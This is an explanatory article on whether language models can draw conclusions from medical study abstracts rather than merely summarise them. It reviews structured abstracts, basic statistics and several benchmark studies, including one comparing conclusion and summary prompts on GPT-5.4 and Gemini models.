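# Can language models draw scientific conclusions from a study's evidence, and is that different from summarising it?

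## What a study's conclusion adds to its results

A research paper usually separates its results, the study's measurements and comparisons, from its conclusion, which states what those results mean. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write both fluently. It is less clear whether a model that writes a conclusion has worked out what the evidence supports, or has condensed the text and phrased it like a conclusion. Medical papers are convenient for studying this question because many have abstracts that put the conclusion under its own heading. Researchers can remove the conclusion, have a model write one from the rest of the abstract, and compare it with the original, as Li, Qian and colleagues did in *MedConclusion* (2026).

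### Structured abstracts

A structured abstract has labelled parts, usually background, methods, results and conclusion. According to *Structured Abstracts*, a guide from the US National Library of Medicine, the format arose in the late 1980s and early 1990s to help health professionals find clinically relevant papers with sound methods.

Part of the motive for more informative abstracts was distrust of their conclusions. Haynes, a Canadian clinical epidemiologist, recalls in *Improving reports of research by more informative abstracts* (2016) that abstracts in the 1980s ran to about 150 words, gave little detail on methods and often ended in claims that the paper's evidence did not support. Many doctors could not check these claims because they had no access to the full text. Haynes wanted abstracts to describe the patients, setting and methods, give the main results, and draw only conclusions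 that the evidence directly supported.

He first proposed that someone other than the authors should write them. The board of *Annals of Internal Medicine* rejected this, partly because it feared that nobody would submit papers to a journal that might dissect them in public. The version that the journal published in 1987, with 358 signatories from 18 countries, left the writing to the authors and gave them instructions. The conclusion in a structured abstract is therefore still the authors' judgement of their own work.

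Structured abstracts spread quickly. Haynes counts 156 in 1987 and 312,504 in 2016 among the journals in MEDLINE, the NLM's index of medical literature. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors now requires them for original research. Haynes is not entirely happy with the result, because the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet* adopted the headings without the detailed instructions, which left it to chance whether an abstract would contain what a critical reader needs. The text under a "Conclusion" heading may not follow from the text above it.

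Trials have more specific guidance. *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts* (Hopewell, Clarke and colleagues, 2008) extends the CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) checklist for authors to abstracts. Its entry for the conclusion is only "general interpretation of the results", but the explanation is stricter. Authors should keep the conclusion consistent with the results in the abstract, state the clinical application without over-generalising, balance benefits against harms and, where it applies, note that doctors should wait for further studies. The example given, from a trial of multivitamins in pregnancy, concludes that the supplements reduced low birth weight and the number of babies small for their age, and had no significant effects on prematurity or fetal death. This is close to a list of the findings, so some good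 conclusions go only a short way beyond the results.

The entry is unchanged in the current checklist. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) add a warning in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* that abstracts frequently contain spin, meaning reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify.

### Reading the results

Readers need a few statistical terms to judge whether a conclusion follows. In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants by chance to a treatment or a comparison group. This tends to even out other differences between the groups, so if the treated group does better, the treatment is the likely reason. In an observational study, researchers record what happens without assigning anything. They may follow exposed and unexposed people over time (a cohort study), compare people who have a disease with people who do not (a case-control study), or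 examine one group at a single moment (a cross-sectional study). Such studies can show that two things go together, but a third factor may explain the link. In one abstract that Li and colleagues reproduce, researchers measured the air pollution that 88 outdoor workers breathed and found higher blood pressure where exposure was higher. They adjusted for age, body mass index, working hours and several other factors, but still wrote only that exposure "is associated with" elevated blood pressure.

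A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one in the study if the treatment had no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that the treatment has no effect, because the calculation already assumes it has none.

A confidence interval shows both the size of an effect and how precisely it was estimated. Researchers calculate a 95% interval by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study, so a narrow interval indicates a precise estimate. No effect means a difference of zero or a ratio of one. Another abstract in Li and colleagues describes a study of 1,915 adults who had survived the first stage of a cardiac arrest, which compared overweight patients with patients of normal weight. The odds of a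 good neurological outcome were 1.35 times as high in the overweight group, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.79. The interval narrowly excludes one, and the true effect could plausibly be trivial or large.

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they are usually also compatible with a range of real effects, especially when the study is small. It is therefore not proof of no effect, though it is easily misread that way. In the cardiac arrest study, 47% of normal-weight patients and 52% of overweight patients were alive after six months, and survival did not differ significantly between the weight groups. A true difference of five percentage points would matter a great deal to patients, but the abstract gives no confidence interval, so readers can't tell from it whether the data rule out a difference of that size.

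The interval can also strengthen a negative finding. A 2020 review of fourteen randomised trials estimated that eating walnuts raised fasting blood glucose by 0.5 mg/dL, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 1.6 and a p-value of 0.371. Healthy fasting levels are roughly 70 to 100 mg/dL, so even the most favourable value in the interval, a fall of 0.6, would be negligible. The narrow interval gave the authors good grounds to write that walnuts do not improve glucose, which the p-value alone would not have done.

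In the 2025 guidance, Hopewell and colleagues cite a review in which industry-funded trials overstated treatment effects by 5% on average, with an interval from −6% to 15%. They describe that result as imprecise and consistent with chance, but they do not infer that industry funding makes no difference. Among trials with a high risk of funder influence, the overstatement was 12%, and the interval (3% to 19%) excluded zero.

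### From result to conclusion

Authors who turn results like these into a conclusion make several judgements, though they seldom set them out one by one.

Drawing a conclusion requires selecting the finding that matters, while a list can report them all. Selecting one can be hard when findings conflict. The EQUATOR Network's *29. Interpretation*, a guide to one item of the CONSORT checklist, uses a trial of drugs to prevent malaria in pregnancy as its model case. Women who took dihydroartemisinin–piperaquine had fewer malaria infections than women on the standard drug. But women on the standard drug had a significantly lower risk of adverse pregnancy outcomes, the main measure the researchers had chosen in advance.

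Interpreting the finding means saying how it answers the study's question. The conclusion turns a difference between two groups, reported in the results, into a claim that a drug works, that a substance is a marker of a disease, or that one thing causes another. At this step, a paper can present an association as causal without any new evidence.

A conclusion's scope is the group of people it covers. The cardiac arrest patients had all regained a heartbeat and reached the emergency department of one specialist hospital between 1992 and 2007. Their doctors' conclusion is about survival "after cardiac arrest", without those restrictions. The doctors may have expected readers to assume the restrictions still applied. A stricter reader would call this a small overgeneralisation, because it extends a result from a sample to a wider population that the researchers did not study.

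How certain a conclusion sounds usually depends on a verb or a single adverb. The same doctors wrote that body mass index "may have no direct influence" on survival, which suits a non-significant difference. But the walnut reviewers wrote that walnuts "may increase" two hormones, leptin and adiponectin, although both intervals lay well away from zero. They stated without a hedge that walnuts had no effect on blood sugar. They may have had reasons to hedge about the hormones, such as doubts about the quality of the trials, but the abstract does not give any.

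Finally, a conclusion may state implications, such as what doctors should do or what researchers should study next, though many don't. Implications depend on costs, harms and alternatives as well as on the result, so they tend to go furthest beyond the data.

A summary needs only some of this. Its writer must also select, but aims to cover the core of every part of the text, including who took part and what the researchers did, details that a conclusion can mostly leave out. A faithful summary keeps the scope and certainty of the original. Adding interpretation or implications that the text doesn't contain would make the summary worse. Concluding and summarising therefore both require selection and careful wording, but only concluding requires deciding what the findings mean.

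The labels do not always fall at that point. One abstract in Li and colleagues, on killing bacterial spores in a Japanese sauce by electrical heating, has a section headed "Significance and impact of the study" before the conclusion. That section already gives better microbiological quality for liquid foods as an implication, so a model that received everything except the conclusion would not have to infer it.

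### The task in formal terms

Li and colleagues define the task as follows. Take a structured abstract and remove its conclusion. Let x be all the remaining parts, joined together, and let y* be the conclusion that the authors published, the reference conclusion. The model produces its own text from x:

ŷ = f(x)

Here f is the model together with its instructions, and ŷ is its output. The model receives the same x in both tasks, and is instructed to infer the missing part when writing a conclusion and to restate the core information in x briefly when writing a summary. Both sets of instructions limit the model to the information in the abstract and forbid new experiments, datasets, numbers or unsupported claims. The evaluation compares ŷ with y*.

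The published conclusion, y*, does not come from x alone. The authors also had the full data, the rest of their paper and years of reading in the field when they wrote it. For the discussion of a full trial report, CONSORT requires authors to interpret their results in the light of "other relevant evidence", ideally a systematic review, which is a study that finds, appraises and combines all the relevant research on a question. A flawless reading of x may therefore not lead to y*. Telling a model to use only x also cannot remove what it learned in training, which may include general medical knowledge and, for an old and freely available abstract, perhaps the published conclusion itself.

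Li and colleagues ask the model for "the most plausible" conclusion that would appear in the abstract. The model therefore has to predict what the study's authors wrote, which is the best-supported conclusion only if they interpreted their evidence well.

### A worked example

Preeclampsia is a dangerous pregnancy disorder marked by high blood pressure. Women who have it tend to excrete more of a substance called inositol phosphoglycan P-type (P-IPG), which may help to relay insulin's signal inside cells. The observational study *Inositol phosphoglycan P-type in infants of preeclamptic mothers* (Scioscia, Robillard and colleagues, 2012) tested whether the extra P-IPG comes from the fetus or newborn. The researchers collected urine from 90 newborns and their mothers on three consecutive days after delivery and sorted the pairs into three groups: preeclampsia, gestational hypertension (high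 blood pressure in pregnancy without preeclampsia) and healthy pregnancy.

The results take up two sentences, and the longer one is hard to parse. It most likely means that mothers excreted more P-IPG than newborns in all three groups on the day of birth (p < 0.05), that women with preeclampsia had higher levels than the other women (p < 0.01), and that the gap between mothers and their babies within the preeclampsia group was also significant (p < 0.01). The difference lasted for at least two days. These results, together with the background and methods, are x.

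The reference conclusion is a single sentence. Taken phrase by phrase, it divides like this:

| Words in the conclusion | Basis in the rest of the abstract | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "confirm" | The background mentions earlier findings of raised P-IPG; the results include no comparison with them | Interpretation |
| "the specificity" | Higher levels in preeclampsia than in the other women | Interpretation |
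| "increase in urinary excretion of P-IPG in preeclamptic mothers" | Higher levels in women with preeclampsia, p < 0.01 | Traceable |
| "at day of birth" | Measurements on day 0 | Traceable |
| "compared to healthy pregnancy and GH" | The methods name both groups (GH is gestational hypertension); the results give no separate figure for each | Partly traceable |
| "does not extend to their newborns" | Mothers excreted more than their own newborns | Interpretation |

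The word "specificity" adds the most to the results. It turns a difference between groups into a claim that the rise belongs to preeclampsia and is not a general effect of pregnancy or high blood pressure. The comparison groups support that much, but they cannot show that the rise is absent in other conditions, which the researchers did not include. The abstract also gives no figure for specificity in the diagnostic sense, which is the share of people without the disease whom a test correctly clears.

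The claim that the increase does not extend to newborns is less well supported than it first appears. Testing it would require comparing the babies of mothers with preeclampsia with the babies of other mothers. The abstract instead compares mothers with their own babies, and mothers had the higher levels in every group, including the healthy one. A baby could excrete less than its mother and still excrete more than other babies. The full paper may well contain the missing comparison, but a model that sees only x does not have it, and a careful model might leave out the reference conclusion's claim about newborns.

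A summary of the same text would mention the 90 newborns and their mothers, the three groups and the three days of urine samples. It would report that mothers excreted more than newborns throughout, with the highest levels in preeclampsia, and it might well include the p-values. The study's conclusion has no numbers and leaves out both the sample and the finding that the difference persisted after birth.

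That omitted finding bears on the abstract's opening question. If the mother's P-IPG levels stay high for two days after the birth, the baby is a less likely source, unless P-IPG clears slowly. Scioscia and colleagues do not say in their conclusion whether the newborn is the source. A model that wrote "these findings argue against the newborn as the source of P-IPG" would have answered the study's question more directly than they did, but would have departed from the reference conclusion.

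## Four views of what a model does when it writes a conclusion

Since at least 2019, researchers have been removing conclusions from medical texts and having models write the missing conclusions. Some wanted to test reasoning, while others wanted to shorten hospital reports or needed many training examples. They seldom argue with one another directly, so much of their disagreement shows only in how they set up their experiments. They hold four views, some of which are compatible. For example, one can think that drawing a conclusion takes reasoning and also that models do it badly.

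### Conclusion writing as reasoning

Li and colleagues treat drawing a conclusion from evidence as a different reasoning task from answering exam questions or checking claims, two common tests of a model's medical reasoning. Those tasks give the model a question or claim, whereas a model that writes a conclusion has to produce the claim itself. Structured abstracts also make the task easy to set up, because authors have already written millions of conclusions that can serve as answers.

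The view is most convincing when a conclusion contains an idea that no earlier sentence states. *SuMe* (Bastan, Shankar and colleagues, 2022) reproduces an example from an experiment on rats. Researchers infused a chemical into a brain region called the hippocampus. The rats became hyperactive and lost some of their prepulse inhibition, the normal weakening of a startle when a fainter stimulus comes just before the startling one. Injecting a drug beforehand stopped the hyperactivity completely but did not change the effect on startle. The researchers concluded that dopamine mechanisms are "differentially involved" in the two effects. Shortening the results would not produce that conclusion, because a reader has to know what the injected drug acts on and notice that it stopped one effect but not the other.

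In *PubMedQA*, Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) tried to test whether models can draw a conclusion without asking them to write one. They collected papers whose titles are questions, such as whether taking statins before heart bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) afterwards. They removed the conclusion from each abstract and had models use the rest to answer the title's question with yes, no or maybe. They did not have models write the conclusions because authors' styles vary so much that they expected the task to be extremely hard.

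Jin and colleagues' labelling procedure gives some idea of how much the conclusion adds. Two medical students answered 1,000 of the questions, and only one of them could read the conclusion. Where they disagreed, they discussed the question until they agreed on a label or dropped the question. On the 500 test questions, the student who saw the conclusion matched the final label 90.4% of the time, and the other matched it 78.0% of the time. So the conclusion seems to settle something that the results leave open, even to a trained reader. But with only one student in each role, some of the gap may come from differences between the two students, and both helped decide the final labels. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 55.2%. The best model of 2019, a version of BioBERT (a small language model trained on biomedical text), scored 68.1%.

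Jin and colleagues also examined what kind of reasoning 200 of the questions require. Nearly all (96.5%) involved quantities, and most of those involved comparing groups of patients. In 75.5% of the sample, the abstract also put its numbers into words, for example by calling a rate "significantly lower", and only 21% of the abstracts gave numbers alone. A model could often answer correctly from the words without interpreting any statistics, so the high share of quantitative questions is weaker evidence for the reasoning view than it appears.

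### Conclusion writing as summarising

A conclusion is an expert's short text about a longer one, so several research groups have used conclusions as ready-made summaries. On this view, a model that writes a conclusion picks out the important content and rewords it. The study's authors made any inferences when they wrote their results.

The clearest example is *EchoGen*, in which Tang, Kooragayalu and colleagues (2022) hoped to relieve doctors of writing the conclusions of echocardiogram reports. These reports on ultrasound scans of the heart list findings and end with a conclusion. In one, the findings include "Mild LA enlargement" and the conclusion restates this in a full sentence, saying that the left atrium is mildly dilated. Conclusions were typically about 80% as long as the findings at one hospital and about 30% as long at the other, where doctors therefore had to select more. The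 task is recognisably summarising at both hospitals, but each report is about a single patient, with no sample to generalise from and no treatment effect to interpret. The example is therefore weaker support for the view that writing a research paper's conclusion is summarising.

*Aligning factual consistency for clinical studies summarization through reinforcement learning* (Xiangru Tang, Cohan and Gerstein, 2023) takes the summarising approach. Li and colleagues describe it as work on conclusion-oriented summaries. A summary is factually consistent if it agrees with the facts in its source. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well.

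Shieh, Chuang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding of Medical Randomized Controlled Trials by Conclusion Generation*, take a position between the reasoning and summarising views. They trained two models to write the conclusion of a trial abstract from its background, objective and results, without the methods. One was a pointer-generator network, a design for summarising that can copy words from its source. The other was GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, which they trained further on the trial abstracts. They say that their task differs from summarising because a summary preserves most of the important information, while a conclusion gives the main outcome in a sentence or two. But this is only a difference in how much to keep, so a conclusion in their sense could still be a very selective summary.

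An example from Shieh and colleagues shows that a sentence selected from a study's results can count as a correct conclusion. A Japanese trial compared two drugs, roxatidine and omeprazole, for a form of acid reflux. GPT-2 wrote that both "significantly improved the heartburn score at 4 and 8 weeks", a sentence that appears word for word in the results. Shieh and colleagues present this as a correct conclusion, which it was under their scheme, because they asked only whether the text correctly reported an effect. The trial's own conclusion went further, stating that the two drugs were similarly effective and that roxatidine might therefore be a good choice of treatment.

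When Shieh and colleagues gave GPT-2 only the results, without the background and objective, its score for word overlap with the published conclusion fell from about 30 to 24. They infer that the background and objective matter for understanding the content. They may be right, since a conclusion answers the study's question. But authors also repeat names and phrases from those sections in their conclusions, so a model could score higher by reusing them without understanding the question.

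Bastan and colleagues wanted models to explain biological mechanisms, such as how one protein suppresses another. Few abstracts have a conclusion that does this, but many end with a sentence containing some form of the word "conclude", and a program can find those sentences automatically. Bastan and colleagues therefore trained a model to write those sentences before training it on the mechanisms. The first round of training raised its score on BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, from 47.8 to 49.1. They call all of this summarising, but also write that it takes "nontrivial inferences". So people who call this kind of task summarising don't always mean that the model has nothing to infer.

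One of their tests counts against the idea that selection is the main difficulty. They kept only the half of each abstract that most resembled the correct answer, in effect showing the model where to look. This raised the model's BLEURT score by about one point without the practice stage, and by even less with it. If choosing the right sentences were the hard part, the gain should have been much larger. Bastan and colleagues point out that abstracts contain few irrelevant sentences, so there may be little to gain from selecting among them.

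In *Evaluating Unsupervised Argument Aligners via Generation of Conclusions of Structured Scientific Abstracts*, Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024) compared automatic methods for finding a conclusion's premises, the statements it rests on. Each method picked the five sentences in an abstract that best matched its conclusion, and a model then tried to reconstruct the conclusion from those sentences alone. They scored the reconstructions with ROUGE, which measures the words and phrases two texts share, on the assumption that better premises would allow a closer reconstruction.

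With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, trained on this task, the best method scored 35.60 for single-word overlap with the published conclusion, the complete abstract scored 35.49, and five sentences picked at random scored 33.45. Most of the overlap evidently does not depend on having the right evidence. Five random sentences may be a large part of a short abstract, so they could include good premises by luck, but they also give the model the topic and its vocabulary. A model that has learned how conclusions usually sound can use these to reproduce many of the published conclusion's words, so the score alone is not enough to call this inference.

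Gao and colleagues instead infer that the reasoning in abstracts involves more than similar wording. The best method used mutual information, which measures how much more probable two texts are together than apart, and it beat a method based on plain similarity. The advantage appeared with every model they tried, but on single words it never reached half a point, which is weak support for a claim about scientific reasoning.

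The datasets behind this work vary a great deal in size:

| Work | Texts | Number | What the model produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shieh and colleagues, 2019 | Abstracts of randomised trials, without methods | 189,035 for training, 2,479 for validation | Conclusion |
| Jin and colleagues, 2019 | Abstracts of papers with titles that are questions, or that a program turned into questions | 1,000 with expert labels, 61,200 unlabelled, 211,300 with automatic labels | Yes, no or maybe |
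| Tang and colleagues, 2022 | Echocardiogram reports from two hospitals | 57,085 | Conclusion of the report |
| Bastan and colleagues, 2022 | Abstracts that end with a concluding sentence | 611,000 for practice, about 22,000 for the main task | Conclusion, then a mechanism |
| Xiangru Tang, Cohan and Gerstein, 2023 | Clinical studies | About 200,000, by Li and colleagues' count | Conclusion-oriented summary |
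| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | Structured abstracts from 2022 | 17,436 | Conclusion, from five sentences |

### Models as unreliable writers of conclusions

Other researchers care more about whether models do the task correctly than about what to call it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, argue that models tend to leave out details that limit a finding, making it sound more general than the study warrants. A phrase such as "in adults at one hospital" is easy to drop from a short text because the sentence reads just as well without it. They tested summaries, which are meant to stay close to the source. The problem could well be worse in conclusions, where a model has more freedom to generalise, but they did not test that.

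Researchers who compare models with systematic reviews describe other faults. According to *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025), leading models often fail to reach the reviewers' conclusions from the same studies. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), Jung, Diniz and colleagues found that consumer AI tools often give incomplete conclusions and sometimes contradictory ones. A conclusion can have these faults without overstating the evidence. The three studies together are evidence that models are unreliable, but only Peters and Chin-Yee's is evidence that they exaggerate.

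In one early experiment, Shieh and colleagues recruited ten medical students to judge conclusions for 50 trials. The students decided whether each conclusion reported a statistically significant effect and whether that matched the abstract. They accepted 43 of the 50 published conclusions, and the other seven did not fit the scheme. They accepted 27 of GPT-2's conclusions, or 32 when the model also received the first word of the published conclusion. Across both versions, GPT-2 wrongly reported an effect nine times and wrongly reported no effect eight times. It showed no clear tendency to exaggerate, though the numbers are small.

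In one of those trials, doctors gave oxcarbazepine, an epilepsy drug, to agitated or aggressive patients with dementia. After eight weeks they found no significant differences from the comparison group, only a trend in the drug's favour on one scale (p = 0.07). With the hint, the word "This", GPT-2 wrote that the study "suggests that OXC is effective", perhaps because it was continuing a common opening for a positive conclusion. Without the hint it wrote that the drug "was not effective". Shieh and colleagues count this second answer as correct, but it also claims too much for a non-significant result. The trial researchers wrote more cautiously that they had found "no significant effect".

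Bastan and colleagues had three biomedical experts check 100 outputs from their best model. The experts found that 58 were factually correct and that the abstract supported 53, so at least five were correct without support from the abstract. Such outputs are not conclusions from the study's evidence, though they may be harmless for a reader who only wants a true statement. Only 32 outputs were correct, had support from the abstract and explained the mechanism.

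These error rates are weak evidence about current models, because Shieh and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 that was far weaker than today's chatbots. It had 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. The same kinds of error are still worth looking for, because a more fluent model can make them in more convincing prose.

### Agreement with authors as a poor test

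All of this assumes that somebody knows the right conclusion. Researchers usually take it from the study's authors, but there are reasons to doubt that choice. Haynes remembered abstracts whose closing claims went beyond the evidence, and the 2025 CONSORT guidance warns that spin is still frequent. If authors overstate, a model that overstates in the same way will match their conclusions and score higher than a more careful model.

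Neither Haynes nor the CONSORT guidance makes this point about language models. Li and colleagues add the other part of the argument, cautioning that their scores measure agreement with the published conclusion. A model's text can depart from that conclusion and still be compatible with the abstract. They do not say that authors overstate their conclusions, but their caution makes it hard to treat a high score as proof of sound inference.

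The older datasets give further reasons for doubt, even where authors are honest. Shieh and colleagues suggest that the published conclusions were about twice as long as GPT-2's partly because authors drew on outside knowledge. Five experts checked 125 of Bastan and colleagues' examples and judged that 15% required background knowledge.

What counts as the right conclusion also depends partly on who wrote it. Tang and colleagues trained a model on one hospital's heart reports and tested it on another's, scoring it by how many of its facts matched those in the doctors' conclusions. The scores were 67.9 and 78.3 when the model was tested at the hospital where it had trained, and 28.1 and 24.9 when it was tested at the other. The two hospitals format their reports differently, which probably explains part of the drop, but Tang and colleagues also conclude that institutions disagree about which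 information is important.

Jin and colleagues avoid differences in style by asking for a single word, but they still need a rule for choosing it. They note that the answer to most research questions is, strictly speaking, "maybe", which would make the task trivial. They therefore label a question about a treatment "yes" if the groups differ significantly and "no" if they don't, and keep "maybe" mainly for mixed results. This rule is practical, but a model that read the statistics correctly and answered "maybe" because a trial was too small to tell would be marked wrong.

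In the statin study, 16% of the patients taking statins developed atrial fibrillation after surgery, compared with 33% of those not taking them (p = 0.005). The paper's conclusion was that statins seem to reduce atrial fibrillation after surgery, and the label is "yes". The study appears to be observational, so a cautious reader might accept the association but hesitate over the causal word "reduce".

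A reasonable defence of using authors' conclusions is that authors know their data better than anyone else, and no other source offers millions of free expert answers. When researchers compare two models on the same thousands of abstracts, oddities in single conclusions should largely cancel out, but a shared tendency to overstate would favour whichever model had the same tendency. How serious this is depends on how often and how badly authors overstate, and a warning that spin is frequent does not give a rate. Jung and colleagues take their reference conclusions from systematic reviews. Review authors appraise the quality of a whole body of studies, which should reduce the problem without removing it.

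### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to five points:

- Concluding differs from summarising if it requires a claim that the results do not already state, and is a form of summarising if selecting and rewording are enough.
- Models may systematically claim more than the evidence shows, or they may make mistakes in both directions.
- A model that reaches the right conclusion may have weighed the evidence, or it may have followed phrases such as "significantly lower".
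- Current scoring may recognise a sound conclusion, or it may mainly reward resemblance to what the authors wrote.
- The ability to draw a conclusion from one abstract may or may not extend to many studies that differ in quality and disagree with one another.

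## Is writing a conclusion different from writing a summary?

In the most direct test, from April 2026, Li and colleagues gave two models the same abstracts and asked sometimes for a conclusion and sometimes for a summary. The conclusions agreed more closely than the summaries did with what the studies' authors had written. But most of the difference was in style and the use of numbers, and the models may have produced it without inferring anything.

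### The abstracts and the models

Li and colleagues searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for every paper from 2000 to 2025 with a structured abstract. They removed duplicates, kept only records in English, and required at least three labelled parts, including a conclusion. They identified the conclusions by matching headings against a list of variants, such as "Main conclusion", "Authors' conclusions" and "Conclusions and implications". This left 5,692,839 abstracts from 3,772 journals. That is about nine times as many abstracts as in the next largest collection in their comparison, by Bastan and colleagues.

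They did not filter by type of study, so the collection mixes trials, cohort studies, laboratory experiments, systematic reviews and papers on medical software. They also did not check whether each conclusion follows from the rest of its abstract. An author writing under the heading "Conclusions and implications" has more reason to go beyond the findings than one writing under "Main conclusion", but both texts serve as reference conclusions.

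Testing models on the whole collection would have cost too much, so Li and colleagues drew a random sample of 30,000 abstracts. Fifteen models each wrote one conclusion per abstract. The models ranged from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with about a billion parameters, to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the leading commercial models in early 2026. Li and colleagues switched off "thinking" mode, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, in the general-purpose models where it was optional.

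They did include two models built to reason in this way, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1, and neither matched GPT-5.4. But they capped every output at 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have left these models little room. DeepSeek-R1's outputs were also more than nine times as long as the authors' conclusions, probably because the scored text included its reasoning. So we can't tell from this experiment whether thinking first helps a model draw a conclusion.

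### The five scores

A model judge, GPT-5.4-mini, compared each output with the reference conclusion and gave it five scores from 0 to 100:

- Semantic similarity is how close the two texts are in meaning and core claims.
- Writing style similarity covers tone, phrasing, structure and rhetorical style.
- Non-contradiction is 100 if the texts do not contradict each other and 0 if they contradict each other severely.
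- Numeric consistency is how well numbers, quantities, directions and magnitudes agree. It is also 100 if neither text contains any numbers.
- Formality similarity compares how formal and academic the texts are.

The judge saw only the two conclusions, so it could identify claims that a model made and the authors did not, but it could not check whether the abstract supported them.

GPT-5.4 came first on all five scores. The table shows three of those scores for six of the models, along with the average length of each model's conclusions.

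| Model | Semantic similarity | Non-contradiction | Numeric consistency | Length relative to the authors' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.2 | 84.6 | 88.2 | 2.2 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.9 | 82.0 | 86.9 | 2.3 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 80.2 | 79.8 | 2.7 times |
| Kimi-K2 | 69.8 | 80.9 | 61.6 | 2.9 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.5 | 80.3 | 86.2 | 1.7 times |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 54.2 | 66.1 | 82.7 | 1.8 times |

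The scores separate capable models only weakly, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, scored within three points of GPT-5.4 on meaning. Llama-3.2-1B scored by far the worst of the six models on meaning but beat both Llama-3.1-8B and Kimi-K2 on numeric consistency, which would be surprising if that score measured care with figures.

Every model wrote longer conclusions than the authors did. *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts* found the same pattern earlier in ChatGPT, which averaged 71.7 words for the conclusion of a four-part abstract, against 40.9 for human authors. Its results sections were shorter, at 58.8 words against 85.2, so it gave more of the abstract to interpretation and less to findings than human authors did.

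### Four sets of instructions

Li and colleagues compared conclusions with summaries using only GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, a faster and cheaper model than Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote four prompts, the instructions a model receives with each abstract. Two were for writing a conclusion and two for writing a summary, and one prompt in each pair limited length and style.

Only the conclusion prompts mentioned that part of the abstract was missing. Without limits, the model only had to write in a formal academic style, but with limits it had to match the abstract's style and aim for a set number of sentences and words. Li and colleagues presumably took these targets from the published conclusion. If so, the limits also gave the model a hint about how much the authors had to say.

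| Instructions | Model | Semantic similarity | Style similarity | Non-contradiction | Numeric consistency | Formality similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion, no limits | GPT-5.4 | 73.2 | 71.2 | 84.6 | 88.2 | 89.8 |
| Conclusion, no limits | Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3 | 69.9 | 81.8 | 86.5 | 89.2 |
| Summary, no limits | GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 62.6 | 84.0 | 66.2 | 88.5 |
| Summary, no limits | Gemini 3 Flash | 71.0 | 61.6 | 82.4 | 58.1 | 88.1 |
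| Conclusion, with limits | GPT-5.4 | 70.9 | 69.1 | 82.2 | 91.4 | 87.5 |
| Conclusion, with limits | Gemini 3 Flash | 68.6 | 67.2 | 78.5 | 91.8 | 86.5 |
| Summary, with limits | GPT-5.4 | 65.0 | 60.1 | 78.8 | 74.1 | 85.4 |
| Summary, with limits | Gemini 3 Flash | 64.2 | 62.3 | 75.5 | 77.7 | 85.3 |

Without limits, the models' summaries were almost as close in meaning to the published conclusions as their own conclusions were, scoring 1.1 points lower for GPT-5.4 and 0.3 lower for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's summaries contradicted the published conclusions slightly less than its own conclusions did. But summaries scored more than eight points lower than conclusions on style similarity for both models, and their numeric consistency was 22 points lower for GPT-5.4 and 28 lower for Gemini.

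Li and colleagues also report that meaning scores fall by about 7 to 8 points when the task changes from writing a conclusion to writing a summary. That drop combines two changes, because it compares summaries written with limits to conclusions written without them. Adding limits to the conclusion task lowers the score by 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for Gemini. When both tasks have limits, summaries score 5.9 points lower than conclusions for GPT-5.4 and 4.4 points lower for Gemini.

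This is still several times the difference without length limits. A likely reason is that a long summary has room for the main finding along with the sample, the methods and the minor results. In a summary of only a sentence or two, each detail about the participants leaves less space for the finding. A conclusion of the same length can omit those details. If this explanation is right, the gap in meaning comes mostly from what a model chooses to include when there isn't room for everything.

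The limits included an instruction to match the style of the abstract, yet similarity to the style of the published conclusion fell for three of the four pairs and rose by less than a point for the other. This doesn't necessarily mean the models ignored the instruction, because they had only the background, methods and results to imitate, and authors write those parts differently from conclusions.

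### Across subject categories

Li and colleagues checked whether the gap between conclusions and summaries came from a few unusual fields by comparing GPT-5.4's outputs within each of 112 journal subject categories. Conclusions scored higher than summaries in every category, by 3.8 to 13.7 points on stylistic similarity to the published text and by 11.3 to 41.3 points on numeric consistency.

Differences in meaning were less uniform across categories. The models' conclusions were closer in meaning to the published conclusions than their summaries were, by 6.0 points in immunology and microbiology and by 5.3 in experimental and cognitive psychology. In dentistry, critical care, cancer research and several other categories, the difference was 0.2 points or less. In biotechnology, the summaries were closer in meaning by 4.0 points and contradicted the published conclusions less, by 4.6 points,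 but their numeric consistency was still 27.2 points lower.

Li and colleagues don't explain the biotechnology result. One possible cause is the headings that some biotechnology journals use. The abstract on the Japanese sauce, which comes from a journal in this category, states an implication before its conclusion. A summary of such an abstract would probably repeat the implication, while a model that has to write a further conclusion might write something else. A single abstract can't establish this, and the result could also be chance if the sample contained few biotechnology papers. Li and colleagues don't report the number of abstracts per category or confidence intervals for the differences.

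They conclude that the distinction is a structural property of the two kinds of writing. The category results rule out the possibility that a few fields produced the whole gap. They are weaker evidence about what caused the gap, because every category used the same prompts, judge and scoring rules, any of which could have produced a gap in all of them.

### What the scores reward

The design made some gap in scores almost certain. Li and colleagues scored every output against a published conclusion, but they requested a conclusion only in the conclusion prompts. An output could be exactly the summary they requested and still lose points for lacking the style or content of a conclusion. A fairer design would also score both outputs against a good summary. If the two tasks differ, the summaries should score higher on that comparison.

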